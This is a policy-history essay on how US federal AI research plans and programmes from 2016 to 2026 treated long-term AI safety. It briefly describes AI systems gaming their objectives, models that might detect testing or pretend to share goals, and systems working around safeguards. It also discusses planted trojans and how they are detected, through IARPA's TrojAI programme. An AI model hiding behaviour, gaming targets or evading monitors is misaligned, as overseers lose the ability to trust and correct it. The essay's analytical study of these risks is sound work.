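### What a catastrophic risk institute asked for

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which was not on the 2018 list of respondents, commented on seven of the plan's eight strategies. The institute studies threats to civilisation, but its response doesn't mention superintelligence, self-improving software or any of the four safeguards in the long-term safety passage.

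On Strategy 4, GCRI argued that AI accidents will happen more often as more people use AI, and that each will do more harm as people use it for more important things. Suppose a program runs in 100 hospitals and makes one dangerous mistake a year in each, harming one patient each time. It harms 100 patients a year. If it spreads to 1,000 hospitals and takes over decisions in which a mistake harms five patients, it harms 5,000 a year, although it is no less reliable. GCRI thought that catastrophes might come from the use of AI in crucial sectors such as agriculture, or from general-purpose systems that many sectors share. A fault in a shared system could affect all of those sectors at once.

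GCRI therefore wanted safety research to be "forward-looking". It expected some methods to keep working as AI advanced, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper Amodei had presented in Pittsburgh. For methods that would need redesigning, it cited Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which is about controlling machines more capable than people. This is a sensible answer to Amodei's question of how much engineers can learn from simple systems, but GCRI didn't say which methods belonged in which group.

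GCRI was more original on alignment, asking, "To whom specifically are AI systems aligned?" One of its examples was software that sets the hours of low-wage workers from last-minute data. The software may give a shop manager just enough staff for each afternoon's customers but leave the staff unable to arrange childcare. The 2016 task force had asked for systems that infer the values, goals or intentions of their "users". If the manager is the user, a system that is better at inferring the manager's values will make the staff's problem worse. GCRI wanted designs that serve society as a whole, which are much harder to specify because people disagree.

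An official could have accepted all of this without believing that a machine would ever escape human control. That made the advice easy to take, but it also meant that ordinary safety research would satisfy most of it.

CSET (2022), the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded, more directly advised "caution" about research that could produce general-purpose or human-like AI. It described progress on specifying goals and on alignment as "strong prerequisites" for attempting any project with a realistic chance of producing such a system. This condition would have connected the proposal for general AI in Strategy 1 with the safeguards in Strategy 4, which neither earlier edition had done. But CSET offered no test for which projects had a realistic chance or how much alignment was enough, so an agency that adopted the condition would have had to decide both.

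CSET agreed that human-level systems were probably decades away. It also warned that large language models had made the distinction between narrow and general AI less clear, since one model could handle many subjects and still fall far short of human ability. Any part of the plan that depended on that distinction needed rethinking.

### Two other views of safety

The privacy group EPIC counted five of the eight strategies as promoting AI development and found no equally specific steps for protecting people from AI. In EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), Ben Winters predicted that without concrete steps and benchmarks, the safety goals would not be met or would become "watered down". He wanted the government to ban "inherently unsafe" applications and publish evaluations of the systems it buys. He was mostly concerned about surveillance, manipulation and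 discrimination. The duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control, which EPIC had pressed for in 2018, appeared only as the last of twelve guidelines.

Nabil (2022), whose institute favours free markets, argued in *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* that the plan should not put transparency ahead of accuracy outside fields such as criminal justice. He gave the example of Deep Patient, a program trained on the records of 700,000 hospital patients. It predicted diseases better than comparable systems, but its designers couldn't explain how.

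Nabil's position is reasonable for Deep Patient, because doctors can wait and see which patients fall ill, but it is less reasonable when the first clear evidence of a mistake would be a disaster. If a system might be pursuing a goal its designers never intended, a good record so far is weak evidence of what it will do once it has more power. Examining its internal workings may be the only way to find out in time.

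### Existential risk enters the plan

NITRD dates the third edition to 23 May 2023, nearly five months after the act's deadline. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) replaced the long-term safety passage with three sentences at the end of a section called "Building Safe AI". The Council warned of an "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, which it thought people might develop "through self-modifying AI or other means".

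The wording was much stronger than in 2016, when the task force described software that rewrites itself and asked for safeguards but did not say what would happen without them. The Council now said that humanity's survival or long-term prospects might be at stake.

The 2023 plan named two other long-term risks. People might build AI so deeply into daily life that it causes large problems nobody can predict, or a system might learn to meet its numerical targets while avoiding the task, known as specification gaming. A cleaning robot that covers up a mess to earn its reward is already doing this, so it is odd to call specification gaming a long-term risk, though the consequences would be worse in a more capable machine.

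The Council then said that these risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research", before turning to the security of AI. The 2016 passage has 93 words, 68 of them in the sentence that describes the research. The 2023 passage has 89 words, but only 11 are in its sentence on research, which doesn't describe anything that anyone could build.

| Edition | Wording on long-term risk in Strategy 4 | Research named for it | Other safety topics |
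|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI systems may become capable of "recursive self-improvement" | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, values that survive self-modification | Explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks |
| 2019 | The same | The same four; a new paragraph adds containment methods and benchmarks for "increasingly powerful systems" | The same, with much more on attacks and provable robustness |
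| 2023 | "Existential risk" from general AI, "through self-modifying AI or other means" | None by name | Testing at scale, formal verification, systems made of many AI systems, attacks, the software supply chain |

Other parts of the 2023 text of Strategy 4 loosely resemble some of the old requests. The Council asked for safe methods of "creating, evaluating, deploying, and monitoring AI". It had made nearly the same request in 2019, but that list ended with "containment". People monitor a system to see what it is doing, and contain it to limit what it can do. The drafters may just have preferred the more familiar word, but the change removed what would have been the new text's closest reference to confinement.

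Value alignment appears under security, where the Council listed "appropriate metrics for goal alignment" among the open questions. A good metric would be valuable for checking whether a system has the right goals, but researchers would still need a way to give it those goals.

The request for provable values has become a request for formal verification, which means proving that a program follows stated rules. An engineer might prove that a lift's software never opens the doors between floors. Engineers can already do this for small programs. Formal verification works only for rules that somebody has written down, and it is hard to write a rule that requires an AI system to keep wanting what people want.

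### How much testing is enough

The Council's main question in Strategy 4 was how much testing is enough for a system that may answer differently each time and that nobody can fully explain. A standard calculation gives an idea of the difficulty. If a system has a chance *p* of failing dangerously in each use, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

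Suppose a hospital wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 or worse, with 95 per cent confidence. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still pass 10,000 tests in a row about 37 per cent of the time. It would pass 30,000 in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so the hospital needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, it needs about three million.

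The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same afterwards. The second assumption is false for a system that rewrites itself, and the first may be false for one that can tell when people are testing it. More tests wouldn't fix either problem. The Council's question is therefore a good one for today's systems, but an answer to it could leave the problem of self-modifying software no closer to a solution than it was in 2016.

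### Why the wording changed

The 2023 edition lists a writing team of 27 people. Ten of them worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on measurement and standards, and this fits the edition's attention to testing. The team included nobody from IARPA or DARPA and none of the four people who had co-chaired the drafting bodies in 2016.

There is no record of who wrote the sentence on existential risk. GCRI and CSET, two of the groups most likely to agree with it, had not used the phrase in their comments, so the government was blunter than they were. Whoever wrote it may have been repeating a phrase that was in the newspapers that spring. ChatGPT had been released six months earlier, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

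The loss of the four safeguards needs a different explanation, and the simplest is how the drafters worked. In 2019 they kept the old text, so the passage survived by default. In 2023 they rewrote Strategy 4 in two pages and reduced its five headings to two. Text that nobody defended was likely to be cut, and GCRI, which might have defended the safeguards, had not mentioned them.

The National Science and Technology Council also rewrote the section on general-purpose AI in Strategy 1. The new version discussed large models such as GPT-4, whose skills "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains", and left out the old estimate that general AI was decades away. This was roughly what CSET had wanted. The Council also referred readers of Strategy 1 to Strategies 3 and 4 for work on assurance and trust, and asked for "appropriate safeguards" in large models, but it did not make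 alignment a prerequisite for anything. The proposal to pursue general-purpose AI is on page 5, and the warning about existential risk is on page 17.

The opening pages of the 2023 edition describe the subcommittee on machine learning and AI as watching for "important technology milestones" in the government, in companies and abroad. This seems to revive, at least on paper, what recommendations 10 to 12 of the 2016 policy report had proposed and the 2019 description of the subcommittee's duties had left out. The new description doesn't mention General AI, and no public report of any milestones seems to have followed.

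### The 2025 request for comments

President Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 29 April, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked how the government could rewrite Biden's plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The new plan would cover the next three to five years.

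It would also pay special attention to research that industry was unlikely to do. The subcommittee had given NITRD a similar instruction in 2016, and the reasoning still applied to long-term safety. The notice said that companies prefer work with quick returns, but it made this argument about national security, public infrastructure and scientific discovery. Safety was not among its dozen or so examples of research to fund. The nearest were systems that stay robust in changing surroundings, and research on "AI standards, security and reliability". The notice said that many other areas could be relevant, so anyone could still raise long-term safety.

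A forum post, *U.S. Government Seeks Input on National AI R&D Strategic Plan*, described the request for input as an opportunity to steer government funding towards AI safety. NITRD published 333 responses, about twice as many as OSTP had received in 2016.

The organisations that replied asked for very different things. The Center for Health Security (2025), which was concerned with biological catastrophes, wanted money and computing power for AI that could detect outbreaks sooner and speed up vaccine development. MITRE, the nonprofit that had asked in 2018 for specific outcomes and a lead agency for each, now proposed "Grand Challenges", problems of strategic importance that private investment was unlikely to solve. Keeping a very capable system under control could qualify, and it would then need a clear test of success, which the 2016 passage lacked.

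In *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked the government to change the plan's purpose by making "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research. It added that the plan had "always reflected the priorities of the administration". That is true of most of the text but not of the long-term safety passage, which the first Trump administration had reprinted word for word.

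ITIF also wanted research linking the design of AI systems to their performance. Engineers who understood that link would also be better at preventing failures, so a plan aimed at "unlocking AI" could still fund some useful safety work.

### Interpretability, control and robustness

In July 2025, while NITRD had the comments, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The government's web page for it, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" and lists three aims, which are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The plan still has a short section on research into interpretability, control and robustness.

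Suppose the army uses a model to sort satellite photographs, and the model labels a line of lorries as civilian. Interpretability research would help analysts find out whether the label was based on the lorries or on something irrelevant, such as the weather. Robustness means that an enemy can't change the label by painting a pattern on the roofs. Control means that the model can't do more than its operators allow, so it can't call off a patrol because of its own label.

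The White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme on all three with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also wanted academics to use hackathons to test AI systems for weaknesses, and it directed that the next research plan make the three subjects a priority. The Action Plan was a clear improvement in one respect, since the 2016 task force had named no agency to work on long-term safety.

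It justified this research on practical grounds. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and the armed forces can't rely on something unpredictable when lives are at stake. It did not cite the danger of a general AI that escapes its owners' control.

Much of the research would be the same for either reason. If researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings, they could compare those goals before and after the model changed itself, which is a practical substitute for the proof the 2016 task force wanted. Control covers much of what the task force meant by confinement and self-monitoring, but none of the three areas corresponds to value learning.

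The difference lies in the failures that researchers test for. An ordinary fault, such as misreading lorries in the rain, will also occur during testing, so the testers will find it. A system with the wrong goals might behave well until it had a reason not to. To prepare for that, researchers have to test their safeguards against a model that is trying to get round them, and a programme whose purpose is reliability may never run such tests.

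### No new edition

As of 6 December 2026, no new edition of the research plan appears to have come out. The 2020 act requires an update at least every three years, so counting from May 2023, the next was due by May 2026. In January 2026, NITRD's home page still featured the 2025 comments. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may have meant this one.

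The 2023 edition therefore remains the latest, although the government has said it wants to replace it. The current administration has neither repeated nor publicly withdrawn the edition's warning about existential risk.

Other documents now guide federal research. In July 2026 the White House issued two that could disrupt how the government chooses which scientists and projects to fund, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* (2026). In August the White House published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which gives agencies guidance on organising research for national security but leaves the budget priorities for 2028 to a separate memorandum. The strategy concedes that nobody knows exactly how some fast-moving technologies will affect national security, or when. This is a more cautious view of technological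 forecasts than the 2016 policy report's, though the strategy doesn't name AI at that point.

Funding for AI was still growing, although Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, not for AI safety research.

### Dropped, renamed or absorbed

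Officials have dropped part of what the 2016 task force asked for. The clearest example is proof that a system will keep its values when it modifies itself, which is missing from Strategy 4 in 2023, the examples in the 2025 request and the three subjects in the Action Plan. It was always the most speculative item, and researchers can't yet state a large model's goals precisely enough to prove anything about them. These were scientific reasons for dropping it, but nobody in the government is known to have given them.

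The terms have changed too, and what the task force called confinement and self-monitoring in 2016 looks a lot like what the White House called control in 2025. But the change in terms doesn't explain why the Council listed less to do about the danger in the 2023 edition, even though it described that danger more plainly than ever, or why the reason for concern changed from software that rewrites itself to models that the armed forces can't predict.

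The best explanation is that long-term safety research was absorbed into nearer-term work. Self-monitoring, which the task force had borrowed from Dietterich and Horvitz's work on ordinary software faults, is now once again a remedy for unreliable machines. Amodei would probably have been content with this in 2016, when he wanted people to work on problems they could test. The change also makes the research safer in one way, since an administration that is impatient with talk of extinction will still fund weapons that operate as directed.

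Under this arrangement, the work may stop too early. A programme meant to make today's models dependable can end once they are dependable enough to use. Someone worried about the risk from general AI would want it to continue, because people will hand more decisions to systems they trust. In 2023 the Council said that this risk exists and needs research. In later documents, the government has mostly asked for the research without mentioning the risk, and has not told agencies to continue once today's models are dependable.

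## Whether the government paid for the research

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. In the policy report, the National Science and Technology Council gave a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. The council did not estimate how much of this went to safety or request a specific amount.

The government wanted more money for AI as a whole. The Council cited an analysis by the president's economic advisers, who thought the country would gain from doubling or tripling its research spending in every field. It also reported that AI researchers could make good use of a large increase. In the research plan, the Council added that its framework could help officials find gaps in the science and "track the Federal R&D investments" meant to fill them. Later budgets have no line for long-term safety, which they would have if anyone had tracked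 the money for it.

### The totals

Officials began counting AI spending consistently only after Trump's 2019 executive order required it. NITRD has published the totals every year since the budget request for fiscal 2020. (A US fiscal year starts in the previous October.) The totals include research that is mainly about AI and the AI portion of other work, such as robotics or data analysis. The latest figures are from the budget supplement NITRD (2026) published in May.

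| Fiscal year | AI research | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.1 billion | Unclassified research |
| 2016 | $1.2 billion | The same, a preliminary estimate |
| 2023 | $3.2 billion | Described as nondefence research |
| 2024 | $3.9 billion | Includes DARPA and the armed forces |
| 2025 | $4.2 billion | The same, estimated |
| 2026 | $2.8 billion | The same, as the president proposed |

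Spending seems to have more than tripled in ten years, but this estimate is rough because the definitions changed. The total labelled "nondefence" includes several Defense Department offices.

NITRD sorts federal computing research into 12 subject areas, and safety isn't one of them. Within AI, it lists six areas of focus. One, security and resilience, includes making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer. That is close to what the 2016 task force wanted, but NITRD doesn't report spending on any of the six.

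NITRD says the accounting follows the strategies in the 2019 edition of the research plan. But the published tables sort the money by agency and subject area, so they don't show how much went to Strategy 4. The closest mention of long-term safety is in a note on what counts as AI research, which lists the ability to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as one example. Finding out what the government paid for requires going through the programmes.

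### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, asked for proposals in August 2016 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted machine learning systems that could explain their decisions without losing much accuracy, and the programme tested the explanations on people. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and they improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter.

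This was explainability, the first of the five areas of safety research in Strategy 4. It wasn't one of the four safeguards for self-modifying software, but it could still help with them by making a wrong goal easier to notice. But people may find an explanation satisfying even when it doesn't describe what the program did.

In August 2017 DARPA asked for proposals for Assured Autonomy, a program on machines that keep learning after their release. Regulators normally certify an aircraft design once, on the assumption that it will stay the same. DARPA wanted engineers to prove what they could in advance, monitor the machine while it ran, and keep updating the argument that it was safe. In one project, a neural network used a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft while separate software checked for signs that the network had become unreliable. If it found any, simpler software could take over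 or stop the plane.

That is a self-monitoring architecture, and the public paid for it. But monitoring this aircraft was easier than the monitoring the task force described, because people agree on where a taxiing aircraft should be and the aircraft couldn't rewrite its monitor.

NITRD's tables give a single AI figure for all of DARPA, an estimated $324 million in 2025, so they do not show what these two programmes cost.

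### TrojAI

IARPA, which Jason Matheny had directed until 2018, introduced TrojAI to researchers in February 2019 and began the work in 2020. A trojan is hidden behaviour that somebody plants in an AI model. Suppose a supplier sells the army a program that identifies vehicles in photographs. The program works perfectly in testing, but it labels any tank with a small yellow square on its roof as a bus. The army can't inspect the supplier's training data, so it needs a way to find the trojan in the finished model.

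*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model, without running it. It is quick and works best on small models when the analyst has similar ones for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan are too faint for this method to detect.

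Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For a model *f* and a suspicious label *t*, such as "bus", the analyst searches for the smallest alteration *δ* for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t* for nearly every photograph *x*

It should take a large alteration to make a clean model classify every photograph as a bus. If a tiny patch is enough, somebody may have planted that response in the model. Searching for such a patch takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues called it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, particularly as the models grew.

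It also found patches that nobody had planted. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, for instance that cows stand on grass, and an attacker can exploit these in the same way as planted patches. Reese and colleagues called them natural trojans, and found that some of the programme's methods could help find and fix ordinary safety flaws as well as sabotage.

A second phase, added in 2022, was about removing trojans. Reese told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that training a smaller model to imitate the larger one was "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. Reese and colleagues were more guarded in the final report, writing that nobody knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model, and that defenders can't be certain they have succeeded.

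Language models were harder still. A trigger can be any phrase, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible triggers of five fragments. Checking a billion a second would take about ten million years. There are cleverer ways to search, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the way a conversation has gone. Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models had made traditional detection methods obsolete.

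TrojAI is relevant to long-term safety because a trojaned model passes its tests and misbehaves later, as a model with the wrong goals might. A method for finding hidden behaviour in trojaned models could also help find it in models with the wrong goals. But trigger inversion looks for a small, specific trigger that an attacker chose. A capable model with bad goals might misbehave in any situation where it expected not to be caught, and there may be no such trigger to find.

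IARPA's spending is hard to trace. The agency takes part in NITRD but has no row in the 2026 budget tables, so they don't show what TrojAI cost. The research was unusually open. IARPA published the data sets and ran a public leaderboard of the detectors, though Reese and colleagues had hoped more outside researchers would take part.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The federal programme closest to the 2016 passage came more than six years later, from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (February 2023), offered $20 million over two years for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000. Larger ones could get up to $1.5 million but had to include experiments on an actual learning system.

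NSF defined unsafe behaviour broadly, to include crashes, wrong predictions and "competently achieving unintended objectives", as when a cleaning robot tips out its dirt to collect it again. NSF wanted methods that would work on the most advanced systems, and suggested that some researchers might need to inspect a model's internal logic to find faults that testing would miss. It rejected proposals that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate.

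Part of the money was private, because Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about advanced AI, recommended $5 million for the programme. If the $20 million includes that grant, donors paid $5 million and taxpayers paid $15 million. The donors' staff could observe the reviews but could not apply for money, and NSF made the decisions.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most were about robots, cars, power grids or learning by trial and error. Researchers at Princeton would build a supervisor that continuously monitors a robot and steps in when necessary. A team in Illinois and South Carolina would help autonomous systems adapt safely to unexpected changes. A team in Virginia would test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations until it failed, then improve it to prevent the same failure.

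Two projects were closer to the worries about general AI. A Harvard project on generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures, had "Near and Long Term" in its title and sought mathematical assurance that systems will not stray from their intended behaviour. One aim of a team at UCLA and Illinois was to align AI systems with human values, although its method was to check and enforce safety constraints rather than learn what people value.

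The $10 million planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 was about 0.3 per cent of that year's AI research spending as NITRD counted it. Mallah had asked the White House for at least 5 per cent, which would have been about $160 million. The comparison is a little unfair because the program wasn't the only federal work on safety, but the other work would have had to total about $150 million to reach Mallah's figure.

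### The standards institute and the AI Forge

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre tests companies' models and works out how to measure what they can do. This helps people decide whether a system is dangerous but doesn't itself make the system safer. NITRD gives no separate figure for the centre, but all of NIST's research mainly about AI came to an estimated $47 million in 2025.

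The centre is also involved in AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF planned to launch in the summer of 2026. According to Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, AI Forge would give universities between about $750,000 and $3 million per project and require them to share their work openly. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan named the same three partners for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, so AI Forge is probably that programme. Projects can last up to a year, whereas the task force had pointed out in 2016 that the foundations of deep learning took more than 30 years.

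### What each safeguard got

| The 2016 request | Closest federal work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Assured Autonomy and several Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects | Public money, mainly for robots and vehicles |
| Confinement during evaluation | NIST's testing of models | Related work only |
| Value learning | The UCLA and Illinois project, and ordinary NSF grants for robots that learn people's preferences | Some public money, but no programme of its own |
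| Values that survive self-modification | None of these programmes | Nothing identifiable |

Of the four, self-monitoring did best at getting government funding, probably because it was the most ordinary. Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed it for cars and household robots, and the government later funded it in both.

Nobody seems to have funded a programme on goals that survive a rewrite. TrojAI produced something like the opposite result, showing that unwanted behaviour can survive attempts to remove it. The table can't rule out classified work, or that an individual researcher studied the problem on a general mathematics or computer science grant.

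NSF's programme dealt with accidents and excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, while TrojAI dealt only with sabotage by outsiders. People worried about general AI have a different case in mind, a system that works around its own safeguards. Researchers could have studied such a system under NSF's rules by analysing its internal logic, but no programme asked them to start from that case.

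### Whether the plan caused any of it

DARPA had been working on Explainable AI for a year before the White House ordered the research plan, so the plan can't have prompted it. The work could have influenced the plan instead, since John Launchbury of DARPA sat on the task force that wrote the plan and asked for explainable systems.

Assured Autonomy came ten months after the plan, and TrojAI more than two years after. Both fit the plan well, since the task force had asked for new ways to verify learning systems and had warned that attackers might contaminate training data, which is one way to plant a trojan. But in their history of TrojAI, Reese and colleagues attribute the programme to the growing power of AI and the needs of the intelligence agencies, and don't mention the plan. Matheny may have brought the same concerns to both the task force and IARPA, which would explain the resemblance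 even if the plan didn't lead to TrojAI.

NSF's call for proposals refers applicants to the foundation's own strategic plan and doesn't cite the national AI plan. It also came out three months before the national plan's 2023 edition warned of existential risk, so that warning didn't inspire it. Open Philanthropy, the private partner, is a more likely influence, since it had funded this kind of research for years and contributed $5 million.

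A missing citation is weak evidence that a plan had no influence, because officials can use a plan to win an argument inside an agency and never mention it in public. But agencies do credit plans when they want to. When NSF announced more than $2 million in planning grants for AI test beds, where new systems can be tried in realistic conditions, it said it was carrying out a priority from the Action Plan. The research plan's most visible effect on federal money was to change how NITRD counts it.

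### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

NSF stopped taking proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in January 2024 and has archived the call. It had planned the program for only two years and did not add a third.

The president's budget for 2026, sent to Congress in May 2025, would have cut spending on AI research by a third, from about $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion. NSF's share would have fallen from $890 million to $517 million, and DARPA's from $324 million to $242 million. DARPA's spending on electronics, however, would have risen by more than a third.

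NITRD said the figures were lower because agencies usually end up spending more on important subjects than they first request, and because agencies were also looking for savings. It warned that the 2026 numbers might differ from what agencies finally spent, since Congress decides the final amounts. The proposal is therefore better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what happened to the research.

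In the spring of 2025, NSF also cancelled more than 1,000 existing grants, mostly ones it connected with diversity or misinformation. The cancellations were not aimed at AI safety, but university researchers who had watched colleagues lose their grants halfway through had a new reason to avoid long projects that depended on federal money.

### What industry neglects

The National Science and Technology Council had wanted federal money to go to research that industry neglects, and in 2016 long-term AI safety looked like a clear example of such research.

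Private donors also funded safety research. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for it in January 2015, about as much as NSF's programme would spend per year eight years later. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals, twice the size of the whole NSF programme. The call's topics included finding out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals, the case that the federal programmes had left out.

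The companies that build the most capable models now do much of this work themselves. They monitor their agents, test them in sandboxes and train models on people's preferences, so three of the task force's four requests have become part of developing their products. The companies don't publish what they spend on this work, and a total would be hard to define, because training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

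The government still needs to pay for safety research. Companies have stronger reasons to fund work that makes their current models usable than work that might show they shouldn't build the next one. Their priorities can also change quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and it disbanded the team ten months later. Philanthropists are steadier, but there are few of them, and they can't require a company to let researchers examine its models.

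The Council's premise still holds, but it now applies to different work. The government would add little today by funding another way to train chatbots on people's preferences. It could add more by funding research that companies have no reason to do, such as methods for outsiders to check a developer's claim that its model is under control.

### The case for general research

Someone who agreed with the policy report could argue that the government funded the right research. On this view, the four safeguards were only aspirations in 2016. No self-modifying system existed to confine, and a proof about one would have depended on guesses about how it worked. Most of those guesses would have been wrong, since few people expected general-purpose AI to come from predicting the next word. Funding for robustness, verification and monitoring at least went to problems that researchers could test,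 and it trained people who could later work on more capable systems.

The record partly supports this argument. Software that monitors a taxiing aircraft uses the same basic design as software that monitors an AI agent. IARPA was looking for sabotage and also found accidental flaws. NSF's call for proposals was broad enough to cover both chatbots and power grids, and the Harvard project studied generative AI in the first round.

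But the argument depends on methods carrying over from one kind of system to another, which IARPA's TrojAI program tested fairly directly. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model. When large language models arrived, there were too many possible triggers for the detectors to handle. Moving from images to language is also a much smaller change than the one Amodei described.

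This doesn't show that direct work on the four safeguards would have done better. A confinement scheme designed in 2017 might have gone out of date just as fast, and trigger inversion held up better than weight analysis as models grew. General research was a sensible place to begin, but somebody has to retest the old methods on each new generation of models. That work is dull and not very expensive, and a company with a product to release has little interest in it.
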